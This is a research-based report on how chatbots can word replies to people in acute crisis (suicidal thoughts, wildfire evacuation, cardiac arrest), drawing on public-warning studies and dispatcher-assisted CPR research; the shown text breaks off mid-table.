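# How Conversational AI Should Communicate with People in Acute Crisis

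## What a reply to someone in crisis has to do

Crisis communication means giving people in danger the information and support they need to get out of it. Governments issue public warnings, emergency call-takers give instructions over the phone, and crisis lines offer conversation with trained people by phone, text or chat. People in danger now also write to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which use large language models to write a new reply to each message. A crisis is acute when a person may die or be seriously injured within minutes to days and what they do next matters. A protective action is anything the person does to reduce the danger, such as leaving the house, starting chest compressions or calling a crisis line.

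Nobody has a reliable count of these conversations. The most direct estimate is for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so that is about 1.2 million people a week, the figure behind ABC7 News' headline *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, a small change in how they are counted can change the estimate a lot, and that a detector broad enough to catch most people at risk will also flag some who are not. The estimate also leaves out people who only hint at suicide. It is more than a year old and covers only one product, whose audience has since grown.

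Surveys cover more people but measure chatbot use for milder distress. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and asked whether they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% had, compared with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, 63.3% had told no one, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that 35.2% of adults aged 18 to 49 in a commercial online panel used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly, though people who join such panels probably spend more time online than most. A policy brief from May 2026, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, cites survey shares of roughly 24% of adults in the United States, 37% in the United Kingdom and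 28% in Australia, but notes that robust data do not exist yet. None of these surveys counts people who message a chatbot during an immediate emergency, such as when a fire is approaching or someone beside them has stopped breathing.

### Three people who write to a chatbot

A student, alone at two in the morning, types that she cannot see a reason to be here tomorrow. A homeowner smells smoke, sees a glow behind the ridge and asks whether he should leave. A daughter finds her father unresponsive on the kitchen floor and asks what could be wrong. All three need to do something soon that probably involves another person, but something different is stopping each of them.

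The student may know that crisis lines exist, but despair and isolation make it hard for her to use them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, summarises a theory that the desire for suicide can arise when a person feels both that she is a burden on others and that she does not belong among them. Both feelings also make it harder to ask for help. A person who thinks she is a burden, for example, will hesitate to wake a friend. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear the police or an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward.

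A chatbot avoids many of the barriers to asking a person for help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About a third had feared that people would judge them, about a third had no professional or peer within reach at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. A clinician whom the researchers interviewed said that people often think about suicide and about getting help at the same time, so a person who has started typing has already made a small move towards help. Afterwards, 60% of the respondents took a step supported by evidence from human crisis care: 22% used a coping technique, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. None reported contacting a helpline, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one.

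These accounts need careful interpretation because the respondents came through the website and newsletter of a mental health charity, 79% of them were satisfied with the chatbot, and only four described active suicidal thoughts at the time. We can learn more from them about people in severe distress than about the student in particular. Still, Ajmani and colleagues reasonably conclude from them that a reply should leave the person readier to take a helpful step and less drawn to a harmful one.

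The homeowner already wants to live, but he doesn't know whether the fire is coming his way. Until he does, he will probably stay put, because leaving is disruptive and most people assume they are safe. Disaster researchers have studied this kind of delay for decades, and the next part presents their account of it.

The daughter doesn't need convincing that there is a threat. But she may not recognise what is wrong, may not know what to do, or may know but hold back for fear of hurting her father. If his heart has stopped, he needs chest compressions within minutes. Her first protective action is to call the emergency number on the phone she is typing into and put it on speaker. The call-taker can then send an ambulance and talk her through the compressions. This is called dispatcher-assisted CPR, and the exact wording of the instructions matters. A long reply about the possible causes of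 collapse, however well informed, would delay her call.

### How people come to act on a warning

The Warning Response Model describes what happens between receiving a warning and acting on it. It grew out of work by the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen. *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018) sets out its parts.

1. **Understand.** The person grasps what the message means. The homeowner has to know, for instance, what an "evacuation warning" asks of him and how it differs from an order.
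2. **Believe.** He accepts that the information is accurate.
3. **Personalise.** He recognises that the threat applies to him, in this house. Earlier studies link this recognition to a greater likelihood of taking protective action.
4. **Mill.** He looks for more information and checks it with other people: he calls a neighbour, looks out of the window again, searches online.
5. **Decide.** He settles on what to do.

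The process is less orderly than the numbering makes it look. Sutton and colleagues treat milling as the setting in which the other shifts take place, and it can go on throughout the warning period. It is reasonable for people to confirm a warning before they abandon their homes, and most of us would do the same. But confirming it takes time, and people may not have much in a fast fire.

When the homeowner asks a chatbot whether to leave, he is milling, or seeking more information before he acts. The chatbot can shorten this delay by giving him the missing fact or sending him straight to the office that has it, but raising five new considerations will lengthen it.

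Research has fairly well established which facts he is likely to be missing. It finds that public warnings are more effective when they contain five elements. Sutton and colleagues define these elements, and the right-hand column here has examples for an imaginary fire.

| Element | What it covers | In the homeowner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who is issuing the warning | The county fire service |
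| Hazard | What the threat is physically, and what it can do | A fast wildfire that could cut off the only road |
| Location | The boundaries of the danger, and who is inside them | Every house north of the river |
| Time | When to start acting, and how long there is to do it | Leave now; the road may close within half an hour |
| Guidance | What to do to be safer | Drive south, and do not go back for belongings |

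Leaving one out can make people anxious and unsure what to do. In an earlier set of focus groups that Sutton and colleagues describe, members of the public read a tsunami message sent along the Northern California coast in 2011. The message was vague about where the wave would strike, so readers could not tell whether they or their relatives were in danger and could not decide what to do. Several became extremely anxious, which the researchers attributed to the missing information. Those who voiced fear said they would have to mill, or look for more information.

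According to the same research tradition, a warning should be specific, consistent, clear, accurate, and certain in tone even where the impact is uncertain. A fire service can do this, but a chatbot that does not know where the fire is cannot be both certain and accurate about its location. It can still firmly tell the person to leave if officials have told them to go or they can see flames.

The model fits the other two cases less well. The daughter has nothing to personalise. The student's danger comes from within, and a complete description of the hazard would be useless or harmful to her. But both cases still fit the general idea that people pass through several states of mind before they act, and that a reply helps if it addresses the one the person is in.

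### What stress does to attention

All three are probably taking in less than they normally would. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, state the common view that acute stress narrows attention and shrinks working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, so a person in crisis can absorb little at once. The main support is a meta-analysis of stress experiments by Grant Shields and colleagues, which found that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ideas. Its findings on inhibition, that stress made people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping an automatic response, are disputed. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that the tests had been sorted into the wrong categories, and Shields (2017),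 in *Response*, replied that the sorting was based on earlier research. Individual experiments are small and do not all agree. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, called previous results mixed in both direction and size, and their own study compared 20 healthy volunteers who took a taxing arithmetic test with 20 who rested. The evidence that laboratory stress impairs working memory is still fairly good. We can only guess how large the loss is in someone watching a fire approach, and despair that has built up over weeks may work differently. It seems safe to conclude that a reply should put the urgent thing first and ask for few things at a time. But a reply can also be too short. The tsunami message left out information its readers needed.

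### How a chatbot differs from an alert, a call-taker and a counsellor

In an alert, an authority sends the same message to everyone in an area, and a homeowner cannot reply to ask whether it covers his street. A chatbot can take his question, ask where he is and what he can see, and adapt its next message to his answers. In this respect it is more like a call-taker or a counsellor, and it is available at any hour without a wait.

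A chatbot lacks most of the resources that the call-taker and the counsellor have. The call-taker can send an ambulance and can hear the father's breathing over the line. The counsellor works under what Saltz and Leibowicz describe as a duty of care, with legal rules on when to bring in emergency services, and can ask about past suicide attempts and self-harm, the strongest predictors of future risk. Most chatbots have no access to that history. An ordinary chatbot sees only what the person types or uploads, cannot check whether it is true, and cannot send anyone to help.

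The AI also cannot tell whether anyone is still reading. If the daughter stops typing, she may be doing chest compressions, talking to an ambulance crew, or staring at the screen unable to move. A call-taker would hear which of these was happening. Any message might be the last one the person reads, which is another reason to put the protective action near the top.

Developers have begun to add ways of alerting another person. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of a 7 May announcement, introduces a "trusted contact" feature. An adult user can name one person, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious self-harm concern. The feature extends an earlier system that notifies the parents of teenagers. Both must be set up beforehand, and both can fail. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature.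 It's hard to find*, reported that a person in crisis might struggle with the setup, and Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the notices to parents had failed. The student writing at two in the morning has probably named nobody, so the chatbot can still help only through its replies.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can't ethically give people in danger good or bad replies to compare what happens. Fonseca and colleagues make this point, and instead had language models play seven invented relatives of a person newly diagnosed with dementia, each with a specified personality. This method lets them hold the triggering event constant and change one thing at a time, but it can't show whether a frightened person would have read the whole reply.

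Studies of warnings mostly use hypothetical scenarios. Sutton and colleagues showed 401 people one of four messages about an invented tsunami and asked them to imagine receiving it on their phone, so the study measured what people expect they would do. Recordings of emergency calls show what people actually did when a life was at stake, but those people were speaking by phone to a trained call-taker. Findings from either source need some adapting before they apply to text on a screen.

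*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) is a rare study that followed real users with suicidal thoughts. Clinicians tried to contact any user of Sona, a mental health chatbot, who reported such thoughts on a questionnaire or, in a second phase, disclosed them in conversation. Their first attempt came about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. They reached 25 of 81 people in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second, when they could also text. Alerts from conversations came late because the software assessed each transcript only after the conversation ended. The participants were volunteers from online research panels. All of them had the same safety procedure, so the study cannot show whether a clinician's call made anyone safer.

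## How long and how complete a warning should be

A warning that gives the homeowner all five pieces of information may be longer than a frightened person will read, but a shorter one may leave out something the homeowner needs. American researchers have studied this trade-off mostly through the Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA), a text that US authorities can send to every compatible phone in an area. A WEA could at first hold only 90 characters, or about 15 words. The Federal Communications Commission raised the limit to 360 characters, or about 60 words, in 2019, according to *Development of a Research-Based Short Message Creation Tool for Wildfire Emergencies* (Doermann, 2019).

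The broadest evidence comes from *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014), a study done for the Department of Homeland Security at START, a terrorism research consortium in Maryland. The researchers ran eight experiments with more than 2,100 people, seven focus groups, and 50 interviews in which people read a message aloud and described their thoughts. They later surveyed residents of Boulder, Colorado, about a flood there in September 2013. Their test messages were 90 characters, 140 characters (then the limit for a tweet) or 1,380 characters (about 230 words, a length broadcast alerts already allowed).

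### What longer messages changed

The direct test of length took place in a university laboratory in California. Each of 155 people imagined getting one of four radiation alerts on their phone, then rated how well they understood it, how likely they and others were to be hurt, how frightened they felt, and how likely they were to look for more information before acting, which researchers call milling. The table shows the share who scored above the study's midpoint on each measure. A low figure for milling is good, because milling delays action.

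| Message | Understanding | Personalising | Fright | Milling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alert, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 46% | 54% |
| Improved alert, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 50% | 52% |
| Improved alert, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 57% | 54% |
| Improved alert, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 43% | 29% |

The long message did significantly better than the standard alert on understanding, personalising and milling. The standardised regression coefficients, where 0 means no relationship, were 0.42, 0.25 and −0.35. But besides being longer, the long message named a different agency, ordered its contents differently and included a map showing where the reader was. In a separate experiment, a map of that kind made people more likely to feel that the threat applied to them. The improved 90-character alert is therefore a fairer comparison. The long message still did much better than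 that alert on understanding and milling, but only slightly better on personalising.

Radiation is also a danger few people have experienced, and the right response (go deep inside the nearest solid building, and do not drive away) is not obvious. Three online experiments, one for each length, compared it with a gunman in a shopping mall and a tsunami. The share of people with good understanding rose from 28% at 90 characters to 62% at 1,380 for radiation, from 33% to 59% for the gunman and from 51% to 74% for the tsunami. With the longest message, milling fell from 67% to 51% for radiation but hardly changed for the tsunami. For the gunman, it was lowest at 140 characters. Bean and colleagues did not test the differences between lengths in these experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that longer messages reduce milling mainly when people don't already know what to do.

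This fits the researchers' own view that people need enough detail to know exactly which steps to take, which will take more words for some hazards than for others. They saw nothing special about 1,380 characters.

### Why a short message can slow people down

A short alert is quick to read, but the reader may then spend much longer finding out what it left out. When people in the focus groups read "Take shelter now", they wondered whether their own house was good enough, and one thought that many people would get in the car to look for a shelter. In a radiation emergency, driving could expose them to more radiation than staying where they were. The 140-character version left out "take", and some readers thought "Denver PD Shelter now" meant they should go to a shelter run by the Denver police.

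The Boulder survey found the same kind of confusion after a real alert. Among people who had received the first flood WEA, 29% thought it unlikely that the message was meant for them. The researchers blamed the phrase "in this area", which covers people both in and out of danger. Outdoor sirens along the creek had also broadcast an instruction to go to higher ground. When asked how far above the creek that meant, people gave answers from 0 to 500 feet.

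Each gap in a warning gives people a reason to mill, or look for more information before acting. Even an emergency manager in the focus groups expected to do this before taking shelter. *Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who read short alerts and tweets about a nuclear detonation often found them confusing, hard to believe and impersonal. The messages consistently frightened people but didn't inform them.

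Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) studied this delay directly in *Milling and Public Warnings*. They varied the amount of information in a mobile warning and asked people what they would do next. Those who read longer messages were less inclined to search for information and confirm it before acting. The paper explains this with Emergent Norm Theory, a sociological account of how people in an unfamiliar situation work out together what is happening and what to do. A message that already tells them this leaves them less to work out. The finding supports the START result but is hardly an independent check on it, since the same six researchers wrote both and both dealt with a nuclear threat.

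### Which contents matter most

When a warning has to be short, the guidance and the description of the hazard seem the most important parts to keep. In another START experiment, 468 people read the long radiation message either whole or with one of its five elements missing. Only 17% of those who read it without the guidance had a good grasp of what to do, compared with 52% of those who read the whole message, and milling rose from 46% to 66%. Without the description of the hazard, fewer people understood the risk (33%, down from 55%) or felt that it applied to them (33%, down from 50%). Removing the source, the location or the time did little measurable harm, and people scored slightly higher on some measures without them.

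This doesn't show that a warning can leave out those three elements. The version without a location still mentioned an explosion in Los Angeles, and the version without a time left out only the hour at which the message expired. The guidance took up about two-thirds of the text, so removing it also made the message much shorter. In the Boulder flood, people who had received more information about when the flood would come began avoiding flood areas sooner. No other element was significantly linked to how long people took to do so.

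The newest work suggests that the parts of a warning may have no fixed ranking of importance. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, ran an experiment with seven versions of a message for each of two hazards, a wildfire and a chemical release. They compared a complete message with versions that lacked the source, the hazard and its impact, the location, the time or the guidance. The effect of an omission depended on the hazard. This seems reasonable, since someone who smells smoke can partly work out a hazard the message doesn't name, which isn't possible with an odourless gas.

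The best order also changed with length. Among 218 people who read 90-character alerts, those ordered as source, guidance, hazard, location, time did slightly better than those in the standard order, which started with the hazard and ended with the source, though the difference on personalising fell just short of statistical significance. In the 1,380-character version, the same order confused people because they had to read a long list of instructions before they learned what had happened. One participant described "reading and wondering, like, what is happening?" Most wanted the source first, then the hazard, then the guidance.

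In Boulder, how afraid people felt when they read the alert had almost no correlation with how soon they checked the local media (−0.003) or began avoiding flood areas (−0.03). A clear message may still frighten people because it describes something frightening, but these results give a writer no reason to add language meant only to frighten.

### Complete is better, but complete means usable

Long messages usually contain more of the five elements, so it is easy to confuse the two. The tsunami experiment by Sutton and colleagues helps to separate them. The four messages that it compared were:

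- a real National Weather Service warning from 2011, the one that had confused earlier focus groups
- a revised version that named the cities at risk, described what the waves could do and gave specific instructions
- a 140-character version that squeezed in all five elements
- the revised version split into eleven numbered messages of 140 characters

The 140-character message was complete by the usual definition, but it did worst. On a six-point scale of understanding, it averaged 4.27, compared with 4.95 for the revised message, 4.82 for the split version and 4.73 for the vague original. People also found it harder to decide what to do after reading it than after reading the revised message (4.41 against 5.06). These effects are small, with the choice of message accounting for about 5% of the variation in understanding and 3% in deciding. The choice of message made no significant difference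 to personalising or milling, so this experiment did not confirm the finding of Wood and colleagues that longer messages reduce searching.

A warning therefore needs to give each of the five elements more than a word or two. "Evacuate to higher ground" counts as guidance but doesn't specify how high. The 1,380-character tsunami message in the START study recommended ground at least 50 feet high or, failing that, an upper floor of a high-rise building.

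Wording matters even when a message is complete. *The Warning Lexicon*, a phrasebook for people who write alerts under pressure, draws on an analysis of existing content and a review by experts. It covers 48 hazards and their impacts and offers 112 ready-made instructions. Sutton and co-workers then tested it on five hazards: blackouts, police incidents, infectious disease, heavy snow and chemical releases. People who read the Lexicon messages said they understood them better, believed them more and felt more confident that they could act than people who read ordinary alerts, whether or not those alerts were complete.

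### What real alerts contain

Most alerts fall short of even the simple definition. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, examined 6,080 WEAs from 2012 to 2022 and found all five elements in 8.5%. The sample left out National Weather Service alerts, missing-person alerts and tests. Olson broke the results down by length in slides with the same title for the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

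| Element | 90-character alerts | 360-character alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.2% | 91.5% |
| Hazard, by name | 70.3% | 80.6% |
| Guidance | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Time | 32.8% | 53.5% |
| Source | 26.6% | 52.1% |
| All five | 2.9% | 21.1% |

The longer format made a complete alert seven times as likely, but almost four in five of the longer alerts were still incomplete, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. The coding was also fairly generous, because an alert that gave only its expiry time counted as having a time. Only 13.6% of all the alerts gave a time for taking action, and 21.9% described the hazard as well as naming it.

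The pattern holds for fires. *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,284 WEAs sent during American wildfires and found that they included the location, the guidance and the name of the hazard more often than the source, the timing or the consequences of the fire. The problem extends to Brazil, where *Disaster warning messages* found that only 1.83% of the text alerts it studied, sent by civil defence agencies between 2018 and 2023, were complete.

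### One wildfire alert at two lengths

Here is a warning for the homeowner's imaginary fire, with invented place names. The first version uses exactly 90 characters, or 16 words:

> Marlow Fire: Leave now, drive south. Wildfire north of Alder River. Road may close 3:30 PM

The second uses 336 of the 360 characters, or 62 words:

> Marlow County Fire Service: A fast-moving wildfire could cut off Mill Road, the only way out, by 3:30 PM. It has already burned homes. If you are anywhere north of the Alder River, leave now. Drive south on Mill Road to Marlow High School. Take people, pets and medicines. Do not go back for belongings. If you cannot get out, call 911.

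| Element | In 90 characters | In 360 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Marlow Fire | Marlow County Fire Service |
| Hazard | Wildfire | A fast-moving wildfire that has burned homes and could cut off the only way out |
| Location | North of Alder River | Anywhere north of the Alder River |
| Time | Now; road may close 3:30 PM | Leave now; the road could be cut off by 3:30 PM |
| Guidance | Leave, drive south | Drive south on Mill Road to the high school; take people, pets and medicines; do not go back; call 911 if trapped |

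The short alert is nominally as complete as the longer one, but it can be misread. Americans name wildfires after places, so a reader could easily take "Marlow Fire" for the name of the fire and not for the fire service. A hurried reader might also run two sentences together and think that the danger is to River Road. It is unclear whether "north of Alder River" is where the fire is or where people have to leave, and the alert gives no destination. The homeowner would probably have to look up at least one of these things. The longer alert makes them all clear, and its 46 extra words take perhaps 15 seconds to read.

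The short version also gives the instruction before the hazard, as the START results suggest for 90 characters. The long one explains the danger first, so that the homeowner doesn't have to read three or four instructions without knowing why. No START experiment tested 360 characters, and the National Academies noted in 2018 that the research funded by Homeland Security took place before the government adopted that limit. The order of the longer alert is therefore a judgement based on what people wanted from a much longer text.

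Both versions also depend on the writer knowing where the fire is and which road is safe, which a chatbot often will not. *An Experimental Study of Message Strategies for Mobile Alerts and Warnings* (2023) looked at messages for less certain risks. Readers rated messages with safety instructions as more effective than bare notifications, and felt more confident that they could make a good safety decision when messages emphasised their own choice. The paper recommends this kind of wording, with links to more detail, when the location, timing or severity of a danger is unclear. It is not meant for dangers where experts already know what people should do, such as a fire on the next street.

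### From good intentions to action

Nearly all these results come from asking people what they would do, and people tend to overstate how well they would respond. In the tsunami experiment, people who read any of the four messages thought it fairly likely that they would act before checking the information elsewhere, with averages between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 6. Kim, Martel and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Emergency Alert messages*, observed how people responded to alerts during simulations of a shooting and an explosion on a college campus. Only about one in five took protective action at once. Some of the others might have moved faster in real danger, but the result is still a reason to distrust questionnaires as forecasts of what people will do.

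The Boulder survey is the only evidence here linking these questionnaire measures to behaviour in a real disaster, and the link is weak. People who had understood the flood alert better, or felt more strongly that it applied to them, began avoiding flood areas sooner. Both correlations were about −0.13, so each measure explains less than 2% of the variation in delay. The interviews also took place about nine months after the flood, so people who acted early might well have remembered the alert as clearer than it was.

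The length results also may not hold in a crisis, because the participants were sitting safely at a computer or in a laboratory and had been asked to read. If acute stress reduces how much a person can hold in mind, a 230-word message may work less well in a real emergency than it did in the experiments. The emergency managers in the START focus groups worried about this. They accepted that only the longest message contained enough information to keep people as safe as possible, but they still preferred 140 characters because, in their experience, the public doesn't read. Bean and colleagues treated this as opinion against scientific evidence, which seems a little unfair, since none of the experiments tested how much people read when they are afraid.

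The evidence for including specific guidance and a reason for it is much stronger than the evidence for any particular length. A chatbot replying to one homeowner can also be complete in fewer words than a public alert, because it can leave out whatever does not apply to him. The long radiation message had to serve everyone at once, so it needed separate instructions for drivers, for parents with children at school and for people outside the area.

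### Sending the information in parts

Splitting a warning into short messages might give people the detail of a long text without making them take it all in at once. Sutton and colleagues took the idea from research on learning, where people understand material better when they study it in spaced portions than when they cram. People can also start following the first instruction before the rest arrives.

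The eleven-part tsunami warning did significantly better than the single short message on understanding, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the same text in one piece. With only 84 people in that group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The test conditions also favored the method, because the parts were numbered and the wave came from a distant earthquake, with hours to spare. On a real network, parts may arrive late, out of order or not at all. Sutton and colleagues also noted that a nearby earthquake would leave no time for a long series.

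A warning can also put some of its content behind a link. In Boulder, people who remembered receiving a message with a link began avoiding flood areas after 112 minutes on average, compared with 298 minutes for those who did not. The link may not have caused the difference, because people who were already paying attention to the flood may have received more messages and also acted sooner. Links can also fail when people need them. The National Academies recorded a concern that thousands of people opening one within seconds could congest the network.

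A chatbot can split information across messages more easily than an alerting system can, because it can fit each message to the person's last answer. But the person may never see the second message, so the first has to be safe to act on alone. The first message to the homeowner, who can see flames, should tell him to leave now by a route away from the fire, and why. Advice about what to pack can wait until he replies, because he loses nothing important by missing it if he is already driving.

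## How emergency call-takers word instructions

For more than 30 years, emergency call-takers have taught CPR over the phone by giving one short instruction, listening while the caller carries it out, and then giving the next.

Call-takers have very little time to get the words right. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 studies of real calls, reports that survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute without treatment. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR, 2018), which assesses the research behind national CPR guidelines, estimated that the odds of surviving a month without serious brain damage were 1.81 times as high with dispatcher-assisted CPR as with no bystander CPR. It rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

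### Where he is and how he is breathing

Suppose the daughter phones for an ambulance. Under one common script, the call-taker asks for the exact address before asking what happened, so that an ambulance can leave as soon as the urgency is clear. This order suits the ambulance service better than it suits the caller. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in emergency medical service calls* examined 38 calls about people at imminent risk of cardiac arrest. In half of them, the caller wanted to explain the emergency while the call-taker was still asking the opening questions, which caused delays and risked losing information.

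The call-taker then has to work out whether the father's heart has stopped, usually by asking whether he is conscious and whether he is breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, *Part 7* (2025), the American Heart Association's guidelines on basic life support for adults, tells members of the public to assume cardiac arrest. They don't have to feel for a pulse.

The word "normally" matters because as many as 40 to 60% of people in cardiac arrest gasp for a while, and a caller who hears gasping may honestly answer that the person is breathing. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *All sorts of colours of emotions*, interviewed 30 call-handlers in the United Kingdom, and nearly all said that uncertainty about whether the person needed CPR was a barrier. Some said callers confuse "breathing" with "bleeding" on the phone. Call-handlers can ask the caller to say "now" at every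 breath, but one with 18 years' experience described restarting this test five times because the caller kept stopping.

The American Red Cross's *Dispatcher/Telecommunicator-Assisted CPR* reports that no other method, such as having the caller put a hand on the patient's stomach, has done better than the two questions. Nobody has compared the methods in a randomised trial. Call-takers can act on two imperfect answers because chest compressions rarely do serious harm to an unconscious person whose heart is beating, while a delay can kill someone whose heart has stopped.

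### Telling and asking

The call-taker now has to get the daughter to start CPR. *‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) compared how Australian call-takers did this in 424 calls. In all of them, the call-taker had recognised the cardiac arrest, the caller was with the patient, and paramedics later attempted resuscitation.

| How the call-taker introduced CPR | Example | Callers who agreed |
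|---|---|---|
| As a question of willingness | "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |
| As an obligation | "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| As something about to happen | "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |

CPR took place in 85% of all the calls. Of the 66 callers who at first declined, 25 (38%) agreed after the call-taker made several attempts.

Asking works badly, plausibly because "Do you want to?" gives a frightened person a decision to make. She may answer literally and say no, since hardly anyone wants to press on her father's chest. A call-taker who says "We are going to" presents the decision as already made and joins in the work. The daughter can still refuse, but she has to object to do so.

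The study can't confirm this explanation, because the call-takers chose their own words. A call-taker who hears hesitation or a frail voice may switch to a softer question, in which case the caller's reluctance caused the wording rather than resulted from it. The call-takers who speak most directly may also be the most experienced, and may do other things better. Scripts do not always prescribe how call-takers should sound. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state* reports that the Danish protocol does not instruct call-takers to be assertive or encouraging, so their manner can vary with the person and the call.

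The wording probably has some effect of its own, because a caller's reluctance would have to influence the call-taker's wording very strongly to produce the whole 54-point gap. The size of that effect is unknown. A trial that assigned the opening sentence at random could measure it, but ILCOR's 2024 review of the field lists no such trial.

### When the caller refuses

Refusal can be much more common than in these Australian calls. Imbriaco and colleagues cite rates between 23.5% and 50.3%, and attribute them to physical, emotional and language barriers. Better wording can't solve some of these problems. For example, Farquharson and colleagues interviewed call-handlers who often had to ask an elderly caller to move a much heavier person from a bed to the floor.

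Other callers could do CPR but don't think they should. *Caller resistance to perform cardio-pulmonary resuscitation in emergency calls for cardiac arrest* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2020) examines 65 calls in which the caller at first resisted. Some callers said they couldn't do it, while others gave an opinion about the patient, such as "I think it's too late". With the second group, a short statement of purpose ("this is to help him in the meantime") seemed to persuade people, while "it's up to you" did not. The study used conversation analysis, a close reading of how each remark affects the next, so it could describe how persuasion works but not measure how often it succeeds. In one Chinese programme that Imbriaco and colleagues reviewed, callers kept refusing even after the call-taker explained why CPR mattered, because they believed that only medical professionals could help.

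A caller who is screaming in panic may not hear the instruction at all. *Telephone-Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Guided by a Telecommunicator*, which sets out guidance from expert discussion groups, advises call-takers to give their own name, ask for the caller's first name and use it to regain the caller's attention. A call-taker interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* reminds frightened callers that "we're doing this together" and that it is fine not to know how.

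The same interviews describe a man who declined to drag a very ill woman in her nineties onto the floor. The call-taker thought he wanted her to die peacefully, and sympathised with him. Call-takers found it hard to judge when to press and when to accept a refusal, and they can't force anyone. ILCOR also noted that rescuers may suffer trauma whether or not they follow the instructions. Direct wording makes it easier for a willing but frightened person to begin, but callers still have the right to refuse, and such wording may work quite differently with someone who is suicidal.

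### One instruction at a time

Once the daughter agrees, the call-taker tells her, in separate instructions, to lay her father flat on his back, kneel beside him, put the heel of one hand on the centre of his chest, put the other hand on top, and push.

*Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 42 Thai students who had never learned CPR. In a simulated call, half followed the 21-step national script and half followed a script of 16 short commands, each with one action, and a few words of encouragement. With the shorter script, 90.5% of students recognised the cardiac arrest within a minute, compared with 47.6% with the national script, and students rated the mental effort at 4 out of 9 instead of 6. Nobody in either group pushed deep enough during compressions. The students with the shorter script started compressions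 sooner (a median of 188 seconds against 260), but the trial was so small that this difference could easily have been due to chance.

The shorter script also left out the step of confirming the address, which a real call-taker can't skip. Some of the time saved may have come from omitting that step rather than from simpler wording.

Cutting a step can save time. *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024), a review for ILCOR, includes a trial with 99 people. Telling people to undress the manikin first delayed the first compression from 79 to 109 seconds and did not improve the quality of the compressions.

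Rescue breaths can help the patient but are difficult to explain over the phone. An Australian ambulance service dropped the two opening breaths from its instructions and asked callers to give 400 compressions before any breaths. Janet Bray and colleagues compared 3,122 cardiac arrests from before and after the change. The share of patients who received bystander CPR rose from 45% to 55%. Among those who received it and had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can treat, survival to hospital discharge rose from 21% to 29%. Other things may have changed over the same period, but this is one of the few studies in this report that link simpler instructions to survival.

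In a large Japanese registry study, by contrast, 7.5% of adults survived with good brain function when their rescuers were told to give both compressions and breaths, compared with 5.8% when rescuers were told to give compressions only, according to ILCOR's table of results. The callers who received the fuller instructions may have been more capable to begin with. Still, a simpler instruction can leave out something useful even when it gets more people started.

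### "Push hard and fast"

Rescuers should press an adult's chest down at least 5 cm, and many call-takers' scripts used to include that depth. Four studies tested whether plainer words work better. Muzna Mirza and colleagues (2008) reanalysed data from two simulation trials, and Sarah Rodriguez and colleagues (2014) ran a trial with a manikin the size of a six-year-old. Samuel Trethewey and colleagues (2019) compared three wordings in England. Pauline Leong and colleagues (2021) reviewed real calls in Singapore from before and after a script change. The results come from the tables of Dainty and colleagues and ILCOR.

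| Study | People or calls | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirza | 332 people, manikin | "Push down firmly 2 inches" | 29.7 mm deep |
| | | "Push as hard as you can" | 36.4 mm |
| Rodriguez | 128 people, child manikin | "Push approximately 2 inches" | 36 mm |
| | | "Push as hard as you can" | 43 mm |
| Trethewey | 330 people, manikin | "Approximately 5 cm" | 35.4 mm |
| | | "At least 5 cm" | 40.9 mm |
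| | | "Hard and fast" | 46.8 mm |
| Leong | 1,296 real calls | "Push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" | 34.4 seconds from instruction to first compression |
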